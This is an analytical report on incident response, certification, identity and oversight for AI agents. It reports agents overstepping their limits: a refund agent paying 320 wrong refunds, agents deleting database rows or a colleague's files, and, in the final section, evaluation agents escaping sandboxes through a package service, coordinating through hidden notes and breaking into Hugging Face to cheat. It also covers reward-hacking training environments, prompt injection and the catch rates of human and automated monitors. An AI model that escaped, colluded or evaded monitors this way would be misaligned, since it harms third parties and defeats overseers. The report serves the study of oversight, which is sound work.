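By 01:20 the agent had paid 320 wrong refunds, worth $14,400. If nobody had noticed until staff arrived at 08:00, it would have paid 1,120, worth $50,400. The 90 cancellations reduced the loss to $10,350. If the engineer had spent half an hour copying the evidence before suspending the tool, the retailer would have paid another $2,700.

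The events at 01:35 show a weakness of partial halting. Without its refund tool, the agent could no longer pay anybody, but it could still make promises in the retailer's name. The Air Canada chatbot caused trouble only through what it said. A playbook should therefore cover what an agent tells people as well as what it does.

The evidence consists of the conversations, the agent's instructions, the returns policy as it stood that night, the model version and settings, the tool calls, the payment records and a copy of the agent's memory. The memory matters most because, during the evening, the agent had saved a note that sale items were refundable. If the retailer had gone back to the old model without deleting the note, the old model might have followed it.

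The team tells the payment company first, because refunds become harder to cancel once they are complete. It then tells the model's supplier, since other customers may have the same problem. Customer service staff need a short explanation before the morning's calls. The lawyer has 72 hours from 03:00 on Tuesday, until early on Friday, to notify the data protection authority about the emails. She may conclude that 40 names and addresses pose too little risk to require a report, but the retailer must document the breach either way. The AI Act's deadlines do not apply, because refunds are not a high-risk use, and the two American laws cover only developers of frontier models. Whether the supplier should share the loss depends on the contract and the courts.

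Before restarting the agent, the team has to show that it found the cause. It runs the 320 requests through a copy of the failed set-up, with a dummy payment tool, and the copy wrongly refunds nearly all of them. If the copy had refused them, the team would not yet understand the failure, and a clean result from the repaired agent would be little evidence that the repair had worked.

The team then restores the old model, deletes the note and runs each request ten times. The agent grants no refund in 3,200 attempts. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate on these requests is probably below about 1 in 1,000. But repeated runs of the same requests are not fully independent, so the result is weaker evidence about new ones. The team also tries 300 valid requests, since an agent that refuses every refund would pass the first test.

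The agent restarts on Tuesday afternoon with a $50 limit per refund, and for the first week a person approves every refund on a sale item. One wrong request for approval will put the tool back on hold until the team has explained the error. The new model stays out of use until it passes the same tests.

### Whether anybody will use the plan

A common objection is that people write such plans to satisfy an auditor and never open them again. When an incident happens, the phone numbers may be out of date, the named commander may have left, and the switch in step three may no longer exist. Many organisations have no plan at all. The AI Safety Institute cites a 2024 survey in which only a small percentage of small and medium-sized Japanese companies had set up emergency procedures for security incidents. It also distinguishes having a formal structure from being ready, which means that the necessary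 functions actually work.

The usual way to test a playbook is to rehearse it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter, in which staff from several departments talk through an invented incident. It also recommends simulated attacks and timed technical drills in which engineers practise containment and recovery. Staff may discover in a discussion that two managers each expected the other to decide, but they would need a drill to discover that the engineer's account lacks permission to suspend the refund tool. At PocketOS, a practice restore would probably have shown that the backups were stored in the same volume as the data.

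Neither framework gives figures on how much rehearsals help, and Popchanovska and colleagues did not compare organisations that rehearse with those that don't. The case for rehearsals rests on their cost and the problems they can reveal. Suppose six of the retailer's staff spend two hours on a drill at $60 an hour each, which costs $720. The faulty agent was losing $90 a minute, so the drill pays for itself if it shortens one such incident by eight minutes. If it reveals that the engineer would have needed 45 minutes to find somebody with the right permission, removing that delay saves $4,050.

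These savings depend on realistic drills. Staff who know the date will have the playbook open, and a scenario they have practised before mostly tests their memory. At least one drill should happen at night without warning, when the engineer is alone and the commander is asleep. The retailer should also repeat the drill when the agent gets a new tool or model, since either can make the old containment steps incomplete.

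## The case for outside proof through standards, certificates and agent identity

The retailer's staff can check whether their agent's backups work and who took part in the last drill, but its customers, payment company and regulators can't. They don't know the agent's instructions or how many wrong refunds it made last month, and they learn little from a demonstration because the retailer chooses what to show. The case for outside proof is that these people need evidence they can check, and that it should come from someone other than the company that runs the agent.

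Self-assessment creates a conflict of interest. Under the Agentic Trust Framework, an organisation's own staff decide whether an agent has earned more autonomy, and the organisation saves money if they decide it has. Self-assessment is also a problem for honest companies, because buyers can't tell their true claims from a careless competitor's false ones. A certificate helps buyers tell these companies apart only if it is harder for careless companies to get.

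Outside proof can also save work. Suppose a software company sells a refund agent to 300 retailers, and each spends 20 hours investigating it. That makes 6,000 hours of work, most of it duplicated. A single 600-hour audit would take a tenth of the time, and the auditor can read code and logs that the company would never show to 300 customers.

Some buyers already ask for such evidence. KPMG Canada (2026), which sells advice on AI governance and has had its own management system certified, reports that boards and regulators increasingly want companies to demonstrate their controls. In *The accountability gap in autonomous AI*, an article for IBM, Slocum (2026) expects clients to challenge individual transactions as well. They may ask who authorised a transaction, whether the agent did only what its owner had configured it to do, and whether the company can revoke the agent's authority everywhere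 at once. IBM sells identity software, but these are reasonable questions.

Three kinds of proof answer different parts of them.

| Proof | Who issues it | What they examine | How often | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | How the organisation manages AI | At least yearly | How any particular agent behaves |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The company AIUC, using auditors it accredits | One agent's controls and its response to attacks | Controls yearly, technical tests at least quarterly | Agents, tools and versions outside the agreed scope |
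| Identity credential | Usually the organisation that runs the agent | Which agent is acting, for whom and with what permission | At each request, if the receiving system checks | Whether the action is correct |

### Certifying the management system

ISO/IEC 42001 is the first international standard for AI management systems, according to the Estonian standards body EVS (*ISO/IEC 42001*). KPMG (2025) describes an AI management system as a structured set of policies, processes and controls for designing, developing, deploying and using AI. The system defines who is responsible for what and includes procedures for assessing risks, managing data quality and monitoring AI systems throughout their life.

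The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the standard, but separate certification bodies issue the certificates. A company hires one of these bodies, and the body's auditors first review the company's documents, then look for evidence that staff follow them. The auditors return at least once a year, and the company needs a full recertification every three years. Accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes the extra requirements for those auditing AI management systems. These requirements are meant to show that the auditors are competent, consistent and reliable.

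None of this establishes how a particular agent will behave. The retailer could have held a valid certificate on the night its new model began refunding final-sale items. Its auditors might have confirmed that it had a procedure for approving new models, a named owner for the agent and a playbook for failures, without testing how the agent handled refund requests. Two certified retailers could run agents with error rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, if each had assessed the risk and accepted it.

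The certificate is better evidence of how a company manages the agent than of how the agent behaves. A company that has assigned the agent an owner and monitors its results is more likely to notice wrong refunds and correct them. A buyer who wants to know whether the agent applies the returns policy correctly needs a different test.

It is unclear how many organisations hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of ISO's annual count, lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the older information security standard, but has no entry for ISO/IEC 42001. The accounting firm BDO observes in *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* that certification is less common among companies that use AI only internally. This makes sense if companies seek certificates mainly to reassure customers, but an internal agent that changes databases can do as much damage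 as one sold to others.

### Testing the agent itself

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard addresses threats specific to agents, such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions, which existing certifications don't cover. Its six areas are safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

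The vendor and an auditor first agree on which agent to assess. According to Sensiba, an auditing firm with provisional accreditation, the auditor then reviews the agent's live code, configuration and logs, and the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before it can receive a certificate. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, while the auditor gathers the other evidence and writes the report. Cabahu, a company that sells help with certification through AWS's *axigetik* listing, counts 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones, so two certified agents may have met rather different sets of controls.

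A test with thousands of attacks is much stronger evidence than a policy document, but even a perfect result doesn't rule out a successful attack. Suppose an agent resists all 3,000 attacks in a test. By the 3/n rule, similar attacks probably succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can also invent methods that the testers did not try. The test is even weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes, since an agent that resists every hidden instruction may still misread the rule on final-sale items.

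Scope is the other weakness. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, which lets vendors choose which product to submit and which tools, data flows and setting the audit covers. A vendor could certify a support agent that only reads orders, then sell the retailer a version that also pays refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He also suggests asking for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

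Buyers are getting easier ways to find certified agents. Vendors listed in the Cloud Security Alliance's public STAR registry will be able to add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the same kind of assessment from a long-established certification company. Sensiba also cites a consortium of more than 250 security leaders who support the standard, but this shows interest rather than how many agents have passed.

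### Showing which agent is acting, and for whom

An identity credential lets a computer check which agent is making a request. Many agents instead use an employee's password or a shared account, so the records do not show who acted. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article, warns that sharing credentials creates gaps in accountability. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

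Forkast's *What is agent identity* gives the example of an agent that handles purchasing. The company registers the agent, gives it a unique cryptographic identity, names the procurement director as its owner and limits it to tasks such as reading vendors' proposals. When the agent needs to use another system, the exchange works roughly as follows:

1. The agent uses a secret key to prove its identity to the company's authorisation server.
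2. The server checks the agent's permissions and issues a token, which may work for only a few minutes. The token can name the agent, the person it acts for and the action it may take.
3. The agent sends the token with its request.
4. The receiving system checks that the token is genuine, current and valid for that action, then accepts or refuses the request.
5. The system records both the agent and the person, so that investigators can later trace the action to whoever delegated the authority.

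Most of this technology is older than today's agents. A protocol called SPIFFE gives software an identity, and OAuth 2.0 lets a person delegate limited access without sharing a password. Newer extensions can narrow the permission, for example from "issue refunds" to "refund up to $45 on this order".

A bearer token works for anyone who holds it. The token that the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file worked because Railway's system did not require proof of who was presenting it. NIST recommends an extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the sender to prove that it also holds a matching secret key. A token found in a file would then be useless unless the agent could also access the key.

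A credential does not show that the agent is behaving sensibly. All 320 of the retailer's wrong refunds could have carried valid credentials, because the right agent made them with the right permission. Credentials would have helped afterwards by showing which agent paid each refund and, if the retailer had recorded it, which version was running.

Delegation between agents is harder. WorkOS, which sells identity software, points out that the problems start when one agent creates a second, which then calls a third. The last system in the chain has to check whether the original person's authority still covers the request. Engineers are developing "transaction tokens" that carry information about this authority along the chain and help ensure that it shrinks at each step, but practice lags behind the plans. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that people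 and agents expect more detailed control than existing identity systems provide.

Customers' agents pose a further problem because the retailer does not issue their credentials. If a customer gives an agent her password, the retailer may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, and Visa introduced a protocol in October 2025 for verifying agents that make payments. NIST describes FIDO's work as in its early phases and warns that the secure method will also have to be the easy one. That seems right, since sharing a password takes a customer only a few seconds.

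The available figures suggest that few agents carry such proof, but they come mainly from companies that sell security products. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, collects several of them:

- Arkose Labs, which sells protection against online fraud, reports that 97.7% of the agent sessions it classed as legitimate carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented.
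- In an Arkose survey of 300 business leaders, 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.
- In vendor-sponsored surveys that the Cloud Security Alliance compiled, 43% of organisations relied on shared accounts for agents, 31% let agents use a person's identity, and 68% could not reliably tell agents from people in their logs.

The alliance describes its compilation as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed, and Arkose itself decided which sessions were legitimate. If Arkose's figure is roughly right, only about one legitimate session in 43 carried identification that a website could verify. A retailer that blocked every agent without such identification would lose nearly all the legitimate ones, so retailers cannot yet require proof of identity.

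### What governments have finished

Official work on agent identity is at an early stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues) set out a possible NIST project on applying existing identity standards to agents. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* notes that the project would examine how to trace an agent's action back to the person who delegated the permission. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a talk he gave in November 2026.

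By then the demonstration project was still only planned. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, invites comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, to help decide the project's scope, feasibility and value. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's new term for AI.) The centre has published a summary of the responses and an online collection of resources. Booth (2026) and three NIST colleagues published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October, continuing the series that began in August. These publications can help engineers, but a company cannot be certified against them.

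In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which cover both people's and agents' tokens. Industry has moved faster on agents themselves. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) reached version 1.0 in March. This is close to what NIST intends, as its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* aims to encourage industry-led standards while NIST holds technical meetings and looks for gaps.

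PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity.

The US government's centre for testing AI systems, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the government had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political influence over the centre's findings, while others think closer ties could bring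 it more money and prominence.

CAISSI is still doing some work. Later in November it requested comments on draft guidance, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. But the guidance covers how to run a test, and buyers cannot learn from it how a particular system performed. Without published government results, they depend more heavily on private testers.

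The EU cited the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for postponing its rules on high-risk AI. A company that wants outside proof for an agent in December 2026 therefore has to rely mostly on private schemes and on standards that were not written for agents.

### Paperwork and paid auditors

Critics of certification argue that it rewards companies for producing documents. A risk assessment can be thorough and up to date even if the engineers who run the agent never read it. AIUC-1 includes technical tests, but some of its controls allow the same problem. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists controls against cyber-attacks and catastrophic misuse that require a company to "implement or document" safeguards. CompliancePoint also estimates that a company that already has AI governance may be able to get certified in five to ten weeks. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy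 some requirements on safety and harm to society, and advises buyers to look at the specific tests behind them.

Auditors also have reasons to be lenient. The vendor chooses and pays its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser, who has followed security certifications through several generations, says promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2, a widely used report on service companies' security.

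AIUC's position is more awkward because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the body that writes the standard neither issues certificates nor accredits those who do. Zeltser compares AIUC-1 to credit ratings, where the companies being rated paid the agencies, and this contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

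In Zeno.FM's podcast *AIUC-1*, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a representative of the auditor Schellman argue that insurance through Lloyd's of London gives the tester a stake in the result, and so a reason to be strict. The argument has some force. Suppose an insurer charges $40,000 a year to cover an agent that has a 10% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so the insurer loses $60,000 a year on average by covering the agent. Rating agencies had no comparable loss when a bond failed.

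This incentive works only for losses the tester has to pay. If a vendor buys the certificate without the insurance, or if other insurers carry most of the risk, AIUC can collect its fee and lose little when the agent fails. Insurers also need a record of past losses to set an accurate price, and agents have not been in use for long. Insurance is a useful addition to independent testing, but a buyer should ask who would pay if the agent failed.

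Documents also have some value. If a company writes down which tools its agent may use, its customers can test that claim and hold the company to it. Documents become a problem when a buyer treats them as test results.

### Agents that change between audits

An audit describes an agent on the day the auditor examined it. The following week, the vendor may replace the model, add a tool or rewrite the instructions. If it makes one change a week, quarterly tests examine four of the year's 52 versions. A fault that appears at a random time will exist for six and a half weeks, on average, before the next test. If the fault causes one wrong $45 refund an hour, too few to trigger an alert, the retailer will have lost about $49,000 by the time of that test, which may not cover the fault.

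Some agents do not last long enough for anyone to audit them. Jai Dargan, who runs the identity company Hydden, told Stojan that an agent which lives for a minute "does not show up to a quarterly review". An auditor has to examine the system that creates such agents and the permissions it can grant.

AIUC-1's quarterly tests partly address this problem, and AIUC updates the standard every quarter to reflect new attacks and incidents. Testing every change before release, as in the AWS design, goes further. But if the vendor writes the tests, runs them and reports the results, customers again have to trust its word. An outside tester could run the tests instead and keep some of them secret, so that the vendor cannot simply adjust the agent until it passes.

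Test results could also determine whether an agent receives a credential. *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from The Box Commons, a trade association still being set up, argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without verified behaviour. It proposes that agents should need a behavioural safety credential before deployment, and that the credential should be linked to insurance. Under a strict version, the retailer's new model would have had no authority to pay refunds until it passed the tests, however recently the old model had passed them.

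This would close much of the gap between audits if the tests included refunds for final-sale items. It would also make the tester powerful, since its errors or delays could stop a working agent. A vendor that changes its agent every week would need 52 decisions a year, so most would have to be automatic. Until such a system exists, a contract can provide some of the same protection by requiring the vendor to announce each change of model or tools and supply new test results before the retailer accepts it.

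## Whether reviewers catch dangerous actions

Supporters of human approval and supporters of earned autonomy disagree about what people do when an agent asks for permission. Supporters of approval expect a competent reviewer to refuse dangerous requests often enough to justify the delay. Supporters of earned autonomy, who favour supervision by exception, expect repeated requests to wear down the reviewer's attention until approval becomes a formality. They predict that an automated reviewer will stop more dangerous actions than a person who has to answer every prompt, and that people who no longer answer prompts will still step in when something looks wrong.

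Researchers have now measured some of this. Nearly all the measurements date from 2026, and most concern coding agents.

### From approving to watching

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

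Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, since a beginner who approves each step has little reason to interrupt. On this reading, people who stop approving each step are still supervising, and a law requiring them to approve every action would slow the work without necessarily making it safer.

Experienced users may interrupt more often for less reassuring reasons. Automatic approval probably makes turns longer, so interruptions per turn could rise even if people paid no more attention per minute. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that Claude Code's default settings pushed beginners towards approving each action. People who disliked the product probably left before their 750th session, so beginners and experienced users may be different kinds of user. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per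 session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

An interruption does not always mean that a user caught a mistake. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason and found that users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic did not count dangerous actions, so nobody can tell from these data what share of them users stopped. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

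In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Most had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task (65%), and fewer because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). Nearly two-thirds (64%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did not make up for it with closer review or more safeguards. Those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%).

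Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers' attention may be moving from approval to monitoring, but they leave this as a hypothesis for others to test. Their figures are self-reported, and it can be reasonable not to look closely at a familiar command.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but careful reviewers could produce the same rate. Suppose Ana and Tom each handle 1,000 requests, of which five are dangerous. Ana reads every request and refuses the five dangerous ones, along with 25 that are harmless but unnecessary. Tom reads nothing and refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97%, but Tom probably lets all five dangerous actions through.

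*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, so a high approval rate does not prove that they trust the agent.

An organisation can tell Ana from Tom by planting requests that it knows to be bad. It might write 20 of them, mix them into ordinary work over several weeks, and make sure that none can run whatever the reviewer decides. Ana should refuse nearly all of them, and Tom will probably refuse one or none. The share refused is the catch rate, which the organisation can use to estimate how many real dangerous requests its reviewers missed:

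missed = refused × (1 − catch rate) ÷ catch rate

If reviewers refuse eight real dangerous requests a month and catch 80% of those planted as tests, they are probably missing about two real ones a month. If they catch only 13.6% of the planted requests, the same eight refusals imply that they miss about 51.

Twenty planted requests give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate, since a reviewer who catches 16 could have a true rate from about 56% to 94%. The planted requests also have to resemble real requests. A reviewer who spots a command to erase a whole disk may still approve a refund that is wrong only because of something in the customer's history.

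### Anthropic's comparison of people and auto mode

Anthropic used a planted test in its August 2026 comparison of manual review with auto mode, in which a model, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, and no dangerous command ran.

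The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Supporters of supervision by exception predict this decline, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

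One argument for using a fallible reviewer is that the reviewer and the machine may make different mistakes. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, compared with the 16 or so they would have caught if the two sets of mistakes had been independent. Adding a person to auto mode would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, a gain that hardly justifies prompting someone every few minutes.

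Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. But a model graded the sessions, and users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

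In a third test, the outside firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is only weak evidence that auto mode itself stops attacks, because just 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks. The test also did not include human reviewers for comparison.

Anthropic concludes that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, but it sells Claude Code, commissioned the tests and decided what to publish. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for a modest design flaw to reverse, but the human figure may well understate how often people catch dangerous actions in real work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and approving a deletion in a test environment is not obviously careless. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless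 requests auto mode and the human reviewers each refused in this experiment. A fair comparison needs those figures, because a reviewer could catch every dangerous action by refusing every request.

The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version could stop a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to "fetch the model files" using a second package that steals data.

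### Experiments on human reviewers

Besides automation bias, people may approve a bad request because it leaves out what matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks for approval to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

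In their November 2026 experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them bad. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt displayed | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
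| The same facts, arranged to explain the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from arranging it better could be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people. Even so, the experiment supports the case for approval, because it suggests that some of what looks like carelessness is caused by the prompt, which a developer can fix. Each request takes about twice as long to review.

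Poor approval requests also cause problems outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and links 31 of them to uninformative approval requests. One example it gives is a routine-looking command that runs whatever code a script contains. In 80 of the 290 reports, including some of those 31, the user had turned on automatic approval.

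Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who do not work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. For a second group, a model first allowed eight of the required actions, leaving participants with ten decisions that included all seven overreaching actions. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions.

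These results show no sign that people review more carefully when they get fewer requests, although eighteen requests may be too few to tire anybody. They do not show whether a model can block bad actions alone, because the model passed every excessive action to a person.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance and did worse. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excesses they were asked about. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might want $12 travel insurance without having told the assistant to buy it.

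A browser game provides a much larger but less controlled sample. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure, making 409,000 decisions in over 40,000 plays. The game warned them about threats, yet the average player missed a third of them. The command they missed most often ran a project script called "analyze". Nearly 65% approved it, although the log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside server.

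| Study | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Half | 45% to 76%, depending on the prompt |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% |
| scalex.dev | About a third | About two-thirds |
| Anthropic | One per session | 14% |

People did far worse when bad requests were rare. Rarity is a plausible explanation, because somebody who has just seen 40 safe commands expects the next to be safe, but it may not be the whole explanation, since the studies differ in other ways. Real work is most like the bottom row, though dangerous requests are probably even rarer in real work.

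Doubts about human oversight are older than today's AI agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that promising it can make a faulty system seem acceptable. He wanted government agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before relying on it.

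Gardhouse and colleagues similarly criticise Article 14 of the EU's AI Act for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that it is technically feasible to halt the agent or reverse its actions. They add that the Act requires providers to design oversight measures but does not clearly require deployers to implement them.

### When people dismiss a correct warning

Supervision by exception still depends on human judgement when a machine raises the alarm and a person decides how to respond. Anthropic has reported a failure of this arrangement in its own training. Its models learn partly from scored practice tasks called training environments. Some environments are faulty and reward cheating, which Anthropic has found contributes disproportionately to later misbehaviour. Automated monitors flag suspect environments, and a person judges each flag.

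According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training too long. Anthropic does not say how often this happened, but it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

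False alarms make such mistakes more likely. If 80 of every 100 flags are wrong, a reviewer who dismisses them all without looking is right 80% of the time. The organisation can use the planted test here too, by adding environments with known faults to the queue and counting how many the reviewers dismiss.

### Where automated reviewers fail

An automated reviewer does not get tired, but it may lack information about what the user would allow. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated reviewers in three products on requests that were often vague. In one case, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the reviewer allows the agent to delete a colleague's files.

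| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

These rates aren't directly comparable with the 89% that auto mode caught in Anthropic's experiment, because the tests were very different. Anthropic planted commands that were clearly dangerous, while Yang and colleagues used deliberately ambiguous tasks from the benchmark in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared nowhere in the request or the tools' output. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules, the three reviewers' miss rates on the same actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and the reviewers also blocked fewer permitted actions. Stronger models did not reliably help.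 When the agents themselves received the rules and repeated the tasks, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

Deployers are therefore likely to achieve more by writing down whose files an agent may touch than by buying a better reviewer. The results also leave a role for people, since the user who asked for the deletion probably knows that it should not cover a colleague's files, and could refuse if the approval prompt named the files' owner.

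Published error rates for automated reviewers can also be incomplete. Auto mode's 17% miss rate comes from 52 real actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, so the sample omits excesses that nobody noticed. Anthropic itself says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for somebody who carefully reviews every action. Deployers also cannot assume that today's catch rates will last. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), indicate that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening.

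### A study that would settle the question

The evidence against asking people to approve everything is strong. But supporters of approval mostly recommend asking people to review only a few consequential actions, with enough information to judge them. None of these experiments tested that approach over weeks of ordinary work.

A better study would randomly assign developers to four arrangements: approving every action, approving only consequential ones, auto mode alone, and auto mode with human approval of consequential actions. It would run for at least a month on the developers' own projects. An outside organisation would plant about one bad request per person per week and prevent it from running. Some of these requests should be obviously destructive. Others should be wrong only because of earlier steps, or because of information that the user has and the software lacks. The researchers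 would need to record the harmless actions each arrangement blocked, the time each arrangement took, and how much damage each missed action would have done.

Each group needs about 400 planted requests to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 60%. That requires 100 developers per group for four weeks, or 400 developers across the four groups, and somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to be similar. A large software company could run a study of this size.

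The most informative result would be the share of auto mode's misses that people catch when asked only about consequential actions. If they catch half, a checkpoint is worth its cost wherever mistakes are expensive. If they catch 5%, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment, the money would be better spent on tighter permissions and backups.

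## Whether failures are noticed and stopped in time

If the case for preparation is right, an organisation with good monitoring, staff on call and a written plan should notice a failing agent early enough to limit the harm. In 2026, several AI laboratories and a government institute accidentally tested this when agents reached other organisations' real systems during evaluations of how well AI models could hack. The testers had security teams, detailed logs and more knowledge of agents than almost any deployer, yet most took days or months to notice.

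The largest case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. They got out through flaws in an internal service that supplied their software packages, then broke into Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, has a timeline detailed enough to show where the response failed.

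### Six weeks of warnings

The first signs appeared in ordinary training tasks. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet could not open the files it needed and tried to reach the internet through the package service. On 12 May, another agent left a note in the service asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became an unofficial message board. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access, but agents kept misusing the service throughout June.

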